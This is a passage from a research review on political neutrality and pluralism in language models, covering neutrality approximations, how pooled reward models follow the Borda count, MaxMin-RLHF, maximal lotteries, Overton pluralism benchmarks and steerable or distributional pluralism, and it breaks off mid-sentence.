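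The narrower claim that visible bias does damage has better support. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model is less able to correct people's misconceptions when they see it as partisan. However, trust and better relations between the sides are different outcomes. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked to chatbots that had a party identity. The conversations that reduced polarization were the ones that defied expectations, where a chatbot from the participant's own party disagreed with them or one from the other party agreed. But participants trusted AI less after these conversations than after talking to a chatbot that shared both their party and their view. The trust result comes from an exploratory analysis. If it holds up, a developer who optimises for trust could miss some of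 the mutual understanding that bridging is supposed to produce.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, doubt that any definition can deliver true neutrality. They argue that no point between left and right is neutral, because a moderate view is also a political position. Staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. Neutrality is also hard to verify, since nobody can foresee all the consequences of an answer or be certain of the intentions behind it. Training data and human raters introduce biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still favour one side in a particular answer.

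They conclude that developers can only approximate neutrality, and describe eight ways to approximate it. The first four apply to single answers, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the systems in use.

**Eight approximations of political neutrality, from Fisher and colleagues**

| Approximation | How it works | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users learn nothing, and refusing only one side's questions is itself biased |
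| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | The choice of facts can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The answer presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The answer carries a label describing its bias | The biased content can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | It cannot adapt to what a user needs |
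| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own bias | It may reinforce what users already believe |
| System transparency | The developer documents the model's biases | Users who know about a bias can still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases exist side by side | Contradictory answers can confuse users |

The balanced answers in PARETO are a two-sided form of reasonable pluralism. Maximum equal approval, by contrast, is a way to choose between answers of any kind, so a refusal would win if both sides preferred it to every other answer on offer.

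Some arguments that neutrality is impossible are weak against this definition, because it doesn't require a midpoint between left and right, and researchers can check it with surveys without knowing anyone's intentions. But counting the two sides' approval equally is still a political judgment, and a contentious one where one side has far more power. Stray and colleagues accept that other choices are possible, such as approval in proportion to the size of each side. Maximum equal approval is therefore probably best seen as another approximation of neutrality that is unusually easy to measure.

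Fisher and colleagues also found that GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion. A year later, GPT-5.4 had the widest gap in approval between liberals and conservatives of any default model in PARETO. The model versions and questions differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that presenting several viewpoints isn't enough to win equal approval.

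The sharper disagreement is over whether people need to share a source at all. Under neutrality through diversity, each chatbot could lean openly in its own direction, and users could compare several or pick the one that suits them. Fisher and colleagues concede that this would require developers to be open about their models' biases, which few are, and that most current models lean the same way. Even with a wider choice of chatbots, this approach would counter the separation that Stray and colleagues fear only if people regularly consulted some they disagreed with.

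## Reward models that follow average or majority preference

Developers usually fit a reward model to pooled comparisons from all raters, without recording which side of an issue each rater is on. The result is not quite the average preference or the majority preference, though people tend to describe it as one or the other.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model means finding the scores with the smallest total loss, where each comparison adds

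loss = log(1 + e^−(r_winner − r_loser))

A comparison adds 0.69 to the training loss when the two answers' scores are equal, less when the preferred answer's score is higher, and more when it is lower. When raters disagree about a pair, their comparisons push the gap between the scores in opposite directions. With only two answers, the fitted gap gives each answer a predicted probability of being preferred that equals the share of raters who preferred it.

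With three or more answers, a single set of scores usually can't match the shares for every pair. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the best fit does instead. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, an old voting rule:

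BC(a) = the share of raters who prefer a to b, averaged over all the other answers b

The proof starts from the minimum total loss, where no small change to any score can reduce the loss further. This happens only when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. The predicted average goes up with the answer's score, so a higher actual win rate always means a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

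*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If a colour gets one point each time a person prefers it to another colour, red gets 7 (five against green and two against blue), blue gets 6 (three against each) and green gets 2 (both against blue). Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best.

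The best Bradley-Terry fit puts red about 0.3 above blue and blue about 1.2 above green.

**Five people's colour choices and the best fit**

| Pair | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |

Red's unanimous wins over green raise its score, so the model wrongly predicts that most people prefer red to blue. The averages are still correct, since red wins 70% of its comparisons in both the data and the model.

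Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population. After RLHF, it almost always answered red. When green was not among the options, it answered blue, although the population's preferences between red and blue had not changed.

In the car-free example, a plain count of approvals picks P, which 90% of the opponents reject. A pooled reward model may pick it too. If residents prefer an answer they approve of to one they don't, and toss a coin when they feel the same about both, the Borda order matches the order of total approvals, so P comes first. But suppose residents have full rankings, with supporters ranking the answers P, R, S, Q and opponents Q, R, S, P. Counting wins as before, R gets 200, P 180, Q 120 and S 100, so the compromise, R, wins. If S, which came last, is removed, P beats R by 120 to 100.

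A pooled reward model can therefore reach the same answer as bridging approval more or less by accident. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers and note the classic criticism that these tend to be bland. Bridging is open to the same criticism. But R's Borda rank depends on whether S is in the set, unlike its approval rates with the two sides.

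This dependence can be strong. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, where raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher. The example uses direct preference optimization, which also follows the Borda count, so skipping the reward model doesn't remove the dependence. Some developers first take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the result. Halpern and colleagues point out that this switches to the Copeland rule. Under that rule, which counts how many head-to-head votes an answer wins, blue beats red.

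### When pooling works

Pooling is cheap. Every comparison counts, nobody has to ask raters about their politics, and the developer doesn't have to decide which groups matter.

It also works well when most disagreement is noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if people's judgments vary randomly around each answer's average value, and vary in the same way for every answer, the fitted scores rank answers by average value. Slips and inattention roughly fit this condition. Mild differences in taste fit it less well, but ignoring them does little harm, as when a reader gets a slightly longer poem than they wanted. In the two collections of comparisons described earlier, raters agreed or were close to indifferent on 61% and 76% of pairs, so pooling is probably harmless for much training data.

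The Borda count works badly when a minority cares much more than the majority does. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of value from reading about it and 20% gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 points. But four in five comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the reward model learns to penalise including it. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because they don't record how much anyone cares. Playing down strong preferences can also be a good thing, since a model that catered to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

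Pooling also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Under the Borda count, a voter can sometimes get a better result by ranking a strong rival to their favorite option below its true place in their preferences.

The same paper tested pooling on a real dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each test pair had a safe answer and a "jailbroken" one, which complies with a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. A reward model trained on the harmlessness half scored the jailbroken answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for one trained on the helpfulness half and 25.1% for one trained on both.

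The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the bottom 1% of that range. This cut the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This ranking method penalises answers that raters disagree about. It resembles maximin and needs no group labels.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that a single reward cannot serve groups whose preferences differ. They assume that the population divides into a fixed number of groups, that each group's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model of their own, and that scores are weighted sums of an answer's features. Pooling then mixes the groups' choices in proportion to their shares of the data. The distance between the pooled model's weights φ* and a group's own weights φ_u has a lower bound:

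‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, η is its share of the data, and D is a limit on feature size. If the group's share falls from 50% to 10%, the bound rises by 80%. The paper also shows that a language model trained on the pooled reward must fall short by the group's own standards, by a minimum amount that is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups.

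Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, which is a little strong. The result compares the shared model with one trained for a single group, and no shared model, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF, could match that for every group at once. The theorem shows that some group loses out, but the argument for protecting the group that loses most is moral. The paper takes it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences.

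The method's first stage sorts raters into groups. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with a reward model for each. Each rater joins the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, the developer refits each reward model to its group's members, and these two steps repeat until the groups stop changing. The second stage trains the language model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

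In the first experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. GPT-2, an early language model, wrote positive but long reviews when trained on the pooled reward, and positive, short ones when trained with MaxMin-RLHF. The two preferences barely conflict, since a review can easily be both positive and short.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating 60 raters in two groups. The first stage sorted all 60 correctly after four rounds. When the groups were equal in size, a pooled reward model predicted 70% of group B's choices. When group A outnumbered group B by ten to one, it predicted only 42%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 also judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's, using three sets of opposing preferences.

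**Win rates against the original model**

| Training | Set 1: A | Set 1: B | Set 2: A | Set 2: B | Set 3: A | Set 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Pooled, ten A to one B | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the lopsided pooled model by 10 to 15 points for group B. However, it seems to have been trained on equal groups, which would make the middle row the fairer comparison. Group B's gain over that row is 2 to 8 points, on only 50 test prompts. Group A also did slightly better, so the two groups' preferences were probably fairly compatible.

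A small group also provides little data for training its own reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses this by learning features that the groups share, and it served minorities better than MaxMin-RLHF did, especially very small ones.

Both MaxMin-RLHF and the maximin version of bridging approval try to raise the lowest group score, but they differ in almost everything else.

**MaxMin-RLHF and bridging approval**

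| | MaxMin-RLHF | Bridging approval |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Choices between two answers | Judgments of single answers |
| Groups | Clusters of raters who make similar choices | Sides of an issue, or positions inferred from past ratings |
| What gets a score | The whole model, by its average reward for the worst-off group | Each answer, by its approval across opposing groups |

MaxMin-RLHF averages over prompts. A model could therefore argue for the car-free centre in one answer and against it in the next and still get a decent average score from both sides, even though both answers would fail under bridging approval.

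The scores also mean different things for different groups. Comparisons determine only the gaps between a group's scores, so adding 5 to all of them changes none of the group's predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off. Suppose group A scores two answers 2 and 1, and group B scores them 0 and 3. The lowest score is 0 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so maximin picks the second. Adding 5 to both of group B's scores changes the lowest scores to 2 and 1, so maximin picks the first.

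Shirali and colleagues proved that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores avoid this problem. They conclude that developers should maximise the plain average reward, which pooling doesn't do either. Bridging mostly avoids the problem because approval rates have a natural zero, provided both sides mean roughly the same thing by "approve".

### Other voting rules and sets of rewards

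A pooled reward model can even rank an answer above one that every rater prefers. The Borda count never does this, but that guarantee depends on the reward model being able to give each answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proved that it can fail for linear reward models, which score answers by a weighted sum of features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found the same failure in more flexible models, including small neural networks. These models fit all comparisons with the same parameters, so common comparisons can outweigh a rarer one on which everyone agrees.

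Hollender and Kraiczy restored the guarantee for linear rewards in an idealised setting by spreading the comparisons evenly across all directions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead turns unanimous and majority preferences into constraints on the reward model.

A more radical fix is to replace the single score with a maximal lottery, which gives each answer a probability. The probabilities are chosen so that no other answer would win more than half of its comparisons against an answer drawn at random from the lottery. Developers can approximate a maximal lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that raters would prefer to those of competing models, which are often earlier versions of the same model.

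When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma with a method of this kind, it answered blue whether or not green was an option. They also tested a population in which majorities preferred red to blue, blue to green and green to red. The lottery model gave each colour about a third of the time, while ordinary RLHF settled on one arbitrarily.

"Majority preference" is a fair description of this target, which makes it less like bridging than ordinary RLHF is. If the 60 supporters of the closure all rank P first, P wins every head-to-head vote and the lottery always selects it. The lottery mixes answers only when no single answer beats all the others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that one answer can beat all the others even when there are cycles among the rest.

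Maximal lotteries also have a better guarantee on average value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. Each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably they choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time. Even at that reliability, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5.

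For large β, this limit is roughly β/2, and Nash learning reaches it. The distortion of ordinary RLHF is at least about β, and can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its starting point. These are worst-case figures, so a developer can't infer much from them about a typical prompt. They also concern averages, so a method with low distortion can still serve a minority badly.

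The questions developers ask raters may matter more than the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater is not enough to distinguish people who are indifferent from people who are evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population. A developer could then maximise the product of the values people place on an answer instead of the average. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest, but the first has the higher product, 4 compared with 3 when taking one person from each half. This comes close to the goal of bridging without requiring anyone to name the groups.

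Other researchers use several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) chooses a set in which the share of reward models scoring A above B matches the share of raters who prefer A. The method needs no group labels, and about 1/ε reward models are enough to keep the calibration error below ε. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which also needs no group labels, looks for reward functions that each satisfy a different set of compatible rater choices, so that each hidden group should have one that suits it.

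A set of rewards preserves the disagreement that pooling hides, but it doesn't determine how to handle that disagreement. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses designed to follow particular voting rules. These would make the choice of rule explicit, but the developer would still have to choose one or let each user pick the reward model that suits them.

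## Answers that cover every reasonable view

A developer can train a model to put every group's view into the same answer, instead of choosing between rewards that suit different groups. This target is called Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

### What counts as a reasonable view

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The Overton window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question x. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response to x contains every answer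 in W(x) and no others.

Because the test uses "or", a view can qualify on the evidence even if few people hold it, or on its popularity even if it has little evidence. The definition doesn't specify how many people make up a significant swath. Developers may also add restrictions, such as safety rules, so a popular call for violence need not count as reasonable.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this definition into a score. They count a view as covered when most of the people who hold it feel that the answer represents them:

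coverage(M, x) = (views in W(x) that model M's answer covers) / (all views in W(x))

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over a set of questions, so the maximum is 1.

In the car-free example, the window contains the three positions that S sets out. S covers all three if the people who hold each position feel that S represents it. P and Q cover one each. R, which maximin ranked first, ranks last on coverage because it never states a position and so covers none.

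Among residents without limited mobility, only 44% of supporters and 39% of opponents approve of S, even though it covers every reasonable view. Residents can find their own position fairly stated and still dislike an answer that gives equal space to a position they think is wrong. The gap between coverage and approval may be smaller among real readers than in these invented figures, since Stray and colleagues found that people's ratings of whether an answer included their view correlated strongly with their approval of it.

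### How much of the window models cover

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a benchmark called OvertonBench from 60 questions. Fifteen are political, on topics such as tariffs and the death penalty, and 45 are about everyday values, such as "Is piracy theft?" They recruited 1,208 Americans, representative by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each person three questions. For each question, participants wrote a short statement of their own view and voted on at least ten statements by other people. They also read answers from eight models released in 2024 and 2025, and rated how well each answer represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).

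The researchers used a method adapted from Polis to sort participants into opinion groups based on their votes, and treated each group as one view. A model covers a view if that group gives the model's answer an average rating of at least 4. The groups seem to reflect real differences of opinion. Of the statements they voted on, people agreed with 85% of those from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

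**OvertonBench scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions**

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted by group size | 45 everyday questions | 15 political questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.492 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.433 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.289 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.442 | 0.268 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.395 | 0.358 |
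| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.445 | 0.226 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.427 | 0.261 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.367 | 0.282 |

The models' average score over all 60 questions is 0.39, so on average they leave out more than half of the views. Covering exactly one view per question would score 0.169. Pooling the eight models, so that a view counts if any of them covers it, raises the score to 0.687. Most differences between models are too small to be informative, and only Gemma's score differs significantly from the average. The rankings also depend on the type of question. DeepSeek V3 has the highest score on everyday questions and the lowest on political ones, and o4-mini does nearly the reverse.

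The weighted scores count each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it. In the paper's example, participants held six views on whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Suppose an answer covers the view that laws should be stricter, which about 61% held, and a mixed view that about 5% held. Its unweighted score is 0.33, because it covers two of the six views, but its weighted score is about 0.66.

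The example matches o4-mini's real result on that question. The other seven models covered none of the six views. Since chatbots usually mention several viewpoints on political questions, the strict threshold probably explains these zeros as much as missing content does. An answer can mention a position without the people who hold it feeling mostly represented.

Satisfying only the largest group on each question would give a weighted score of 0.524, higher than every model's except DeepSeek V3's. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. If so, it may be impossible for any single answer to score 1.

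Some newer models have scores, but these are based on a language model's predictions of the ratings people would give. On the political questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions imply scores of 0.348 for Grok-4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's score is lower than that of any of the original eight models, and no newer model scored higher than o4-mini.

These predictions are rough. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between rankings based on human and predicted ratings, but each test replaced only one model's human ratings with predicted ones. Comparing all eight predicted scores directly with the eight human scores gives a rank correlation of about 0.26, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first in the predictions but seventh in the human ratings.

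### Coverage and perceived slant

OvertonBench took its political questions from a study of how politically slanted people think models are. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes the study, in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

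Seven models and 15 questions appear in both studies. Among those models, the ones that covered more views tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. o4-mini, the most pluralistic of the seven on these questions, ranked as the second most slanted in the other study. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a model can seem neutral by giving one generic, centrist answer that leaves out minority views, much like R in the car-free example.

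This is weak evidence for a trade-off. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to +0.50, so the true correlation could easily be zero or positive.

Even if the correlation is real, it need not conflict with the finding that people on both sides approve of balanced answers. No model in OvertonBench came close to full coverage on the political questions, and partial coverage can be lopsided. On gun control, o4-mini covered two views, more than any other model, and missed four. One of the two was the majority's call for stricter laws. The balanced answers in PARETO gave each side a paragraph of equal length. The correlation comes from models that all cover a minority of views, so it is weak evidence about answers that cover them evenly.

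An answer can also mention a view without giving it equal weight. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) looked at how models explain their recommendations in difficult medical cases. The models scored 0.86 on average for mentioning values on both sides, but only 0.61 for giving the two sides balanced emphasis. Readers could reasonably call an answer slanted if it mentions every side but spends most of its words on one.

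The surveys also asked different questions. People in the slant study compared two answers and judged their partisan slant, while people in PARETO said whether they approved of a single answer. A reader can notice that an answer leans a little and still approve of it. Polarization Research Lab also found that instructing a model to be neutral reduced its perceived slant and made users more satisfied. An experiment would have to vary coverage and emphasis separately, on the same questions, to show whether coverage itself makes answers look biased.

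### Training for coverage

Ordinary post-training already moves models some way towards Overton pluralism. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared Llama 2 7B before and after chat training. They sampled five answers to each of 434 contested yes-or-no questions and had GPT-4 classify each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the original model's answers took one side, while most of the chatbot's gave both.

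The chatbot's answers were also about eleven times as long as the original model's, and its five answers to the same question were more alike. More of its variety appeared within each answer, while the original model's was spread across many short ones. In another test, on open-ended questions, most of what the chatbot left out was unhelpful. Still, "both" is a weak standard for pluralism, because political questions in OvertonBench had an average of 9.6 views.

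Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained models directly for coverage. They started from a dataset that pairs social situations with perspectives written by a language model and reviewed by people. After removing duplicates and adding some new perspectives, they had about 30,800 situations with at least five distinct views each.

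The model first learned from examples to list its perspectives and then summarise them. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for each answer had three parts:

- **Coverage**, worth up to 1.5, depends on the share of reference views that the answer matches. A small language model measures how similar each listed view is to each reference view. A pair counts only if each is the other's best match and the similarity passes a threshold, so one reference view can't earn credit twice.
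- **Uniqueness**, worth up to 0.3, depends on the share of listed views that are distinct from one another.
- **Format**, worth up to 0.2, rewards answers with the required structure.

Suppose a prompt has ten reference views, and an answer lists eight distinct views that match five of them. The answer earns 0.9 for 50% coverage, plus full marks for uniqueness (0.3) and format (0.2), for a total reward of 1.4. Adding two restatements of earlier views would lower the uniqueness reward to 0.1 without increasing the coverage reward.

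Fu and colleagues tested the models in two main ways. The first test measured how strongly the answers implied reference views from the same dataset as the training. The second was an adapted version of OvertonBench, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how well answers represented the human participants. Scores from this version are not comparable with the human scores above.

**Results of training for coverage**

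| Model | Reference views implied (0–100) | Adapted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to give several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for coverage | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism (several community models and a summariser) | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted to give several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training helped on both tests, and a small model came close to a far larger one. But the trained model's clear lead over GPT-5.4 disappeared on the test based on real people's opinions. Some of the gain probably came from learning what the dataset's perspectives look like. Fu and colleagues didn't test whether people who disagree would approve of the trained model's answers, and the reward doesn't depend on their approval.

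### Who sets the window

Someone has to decide which views are reasonable before a model can cover them all. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and then removing the unreasonable ones with a second poll or top-down rules. The poll's results depend on whom the developer asks, and top-down rules give the developer considerable power. Sorensen and colleagues accept that pluralism may never be completely neutral, but consider it fairer than having a model pick one reasonable answer arbitrarily.

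OvertonBench mostly avoids this problem by counting every opinion group among its participants as a view. That keeps the researchers' politics out of the list, but it also removes the requirement that a view be reasonable. The range of views it measures is also American, and a British sample would presumably produce different views on gun control.

Wu and Bodhwani argue that a coverage score needs a second score, for validity:

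validity = (views in the answer that people support) / (all views in the answer)

An answer that gave the three car-free positions and two that no resident holds would have perfect coverage but a validity of 0.6. Wu and Bodhwani also want developers to merge paraphrases of the same view and report who proposed the views and who judged them. Merging is especially important when a language model writes the list. In the data that Fu and colleagues started from, more than half of the situations had at least one redundant perspective.

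A developer could also use a different window for each country or group. Wu and Bodhwani found no work on this that met their criteria.

### False balance

A model that gives several sides of every question may present a fringe belief as a serious rival to an established fact. Measurements of pluralism can have the same problem. Lake and colleagues included a question about whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and their method would count an answer of "both" as more pluralistic than a plain "no".

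The distinction between correct and reasonable answers is supposed to prevent this, since a question with a verified answer doesn't need a range of views. It works less well for popular errors. Suppose many residents believe that closing the centre ruined shops in a neighbouring city, but the trade figures show otherwise. The belief could still qualify as reasonable because many people hold it. A safer rule would count popularity only on questions of value. The model could then report the trade figures as fact and set out the different views on what a city centre is for.

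As another remedy, Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do this. The remedy also needs care because support and certainty are different. Readers cannot tell whether a claim about the shops is true from the fact that 40% of residents believe it, and on a question of value, stating the level of support may nudge people towards the majority.

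### Length and rare views

Covering more views usually takes more words. Stray and colleagues object that OvertonScore rewards adding views even when the answer becomes harder to read. An answer that gave even a short paragraph to each of nine or ten views would read more like an encyclopedia entry than a chat reply.

Training can at least remove repetition, though an answer with ten distinct views will still be fairly long. When Fu and colleagues left out the uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer during training but covered no more of the reference views. With the reward, the length levelled off. But weighting uniqueness as heavily as coverage cut the share of reference views that answers implied from 54.6% to 43.7% on prompts with five such views.

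The number of views depends on how finely researchers divide opinion. On OvertonBench's question about gay conversion therapy, the participants fell into 13 opinion groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only two of these, for a score of 0.15, but those two contained 82% of the participants. The published figures imply that 61 people answered the question and that each of the other 11 groups was a single person. An average score of 0.39 therefore partly reflects views that only one participant held, and it does not show that models ignore most public opinion.

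Weighting views by their popularity fixes this but creates another problem. Suppose the 15 residents with limited mobility are the only people who want the closure with exemptions, and an answer gives just the other two positions. Its unweighted score is 0.67, but its weighted score is 0.85. The measure that ignores one-person views therefore also gives only a small penalty for leaving out the people the closure would burden most. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking separately whether an answer includes rare views that people really hold. A developer with limited space would still need a cut-off, and justified representation offers one by using the number of places available to set how large a group must be to be guaranteed a place.

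## Following a chosen view or matching a population

An answer that covers every view soon becomes long. A model can instead give one view at a time and vary it between conversations. Under steerable pluralism, the user chooses the view. Under distributional pluralism, the model picks one at random, with probability equal to the share of a given population that holds it. Neither target involves finding a single answer that everyone could accept.

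In the car-free example, a steerable model would argue for the closure (answer P), against it (answer Q), or for a closure with exemptions, depending on the request. Suppose the 15 residents with limited mobility would all choose exemptions, whatever they think of a plain closure. Out of 100 answers, a distributional model would then argue for the plain closure in about 54, against it in about 31, and for exemptions in about 15. P and Q each get approval from only 10% of one side, so at least 85 of the 100 answers would score very low on bridging approval.

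### What each target requires

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines steerability relative to a list of attributes, which can be values, schools of thought or groups of people. A model is steerable with respect to the list if, for any question x and any attribute a on the list, its answer M(x, a) is consistent with a or follows from it. A model that can argue for and against the closure but not for exemptions is therefore steerable for two of the three positions.

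It isn't enough for the answers to change when the condition does. Wu and Bodhwani propose a test for conditions that name a group of people:

Δ = D(M₀, H_g) − D(M_g, H_g)

H_g is how often real members of group g give each answer. M₀ is how often the model gives each answer with no condition, and M_g is how often it does so under the condition. D measures the distance between two sets of frequencies, so Δ is positive only if the condition brings the model closer to the real group.

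Of the 15 residents with limited mobility, 6 (40%) support a plain closure. Suppose a model supports it 60% of the time by default, and 10% of the time when the prompt asks for the view of a resident with limited mobility. The model has moved in the right direction but overshot, so its distance from the group has risen from 0.20 to 0.30, and Δ is −0.10. Wu and Bodhwani also want the effect to persist when the prompt is reworded, and want the model's answers to stay the same on questions where the groups agree. If the prompt specifies a value instead of a group, there may be no survey to compare with, and people have to judge whether the answer follows from that value.

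The test for distributional pluralism is how far the model's frequencies are from the population's. The simplest measure is total variation distance:

TV(M, H) = ½ Σ |M(y) − H(y)|

The sum runs over all possible answers y. The result is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for the frequencies to match. A model that always argued for the closure would have a distance of 0.46 from the residents. Researchers also use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both sets of frequencies with their average:

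JS(M, H) = ½ KL(M‖Z) + ½ KL(H‖Z), where Z = ½(M + H)

KL(M‖Z) is the sum of M(y) × log(M(y)/Z(y)) over all answers. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no overlap. The model that always argued for the closure would score 0.28.

Both measures can look good even when the model never expresses one of the views. A model that argued for the closure 54 times in 100, against it 46 times, and never for exemptions would have a total variation distance of only 0.15. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately for answers that people give but the model never does.

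### Ways to steer a model

The easiest way to steer a model is to write the condition into the prompt, which needs no training and lets the user change the condition at any time. But developers have already trained the model to tend to give certain kinds of answers, and a sentence in the prompt may not override that training.

In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) reduced the problem by not letting the model choose the answer. Their method, few-shot comparative regression, represents the user's preferences as target numbers, such as 1 for correctness and 0 for length. A language model is given the candidate answers side by side, along with five similar examples that are already scored, and scores each candidate on each attribute. A simple formula then picks the candidate whose scores are closest to the target.

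They tested it on pairs of answers that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and length. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the method picked the answer closer to the target 68.4% of the time, compared with 57.2% when the target was described in the prompt and the model chose. On moral questions, with attributes such as care, loyalty and authority, the figures were 58.9% and 54.8%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so steering by moral values is still fairly weak. In the main experiments, which used smaller models, prompting did especially badly on targets that were low on every attribute, because the models kept choosing the more helpful or more caring answer. This matters more for moral attributes, since a user might well want an answer that puts less weight on authority, while few want an incoherent one. The method also only chooses between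 existing answers, so something else has to write a good one for each view.

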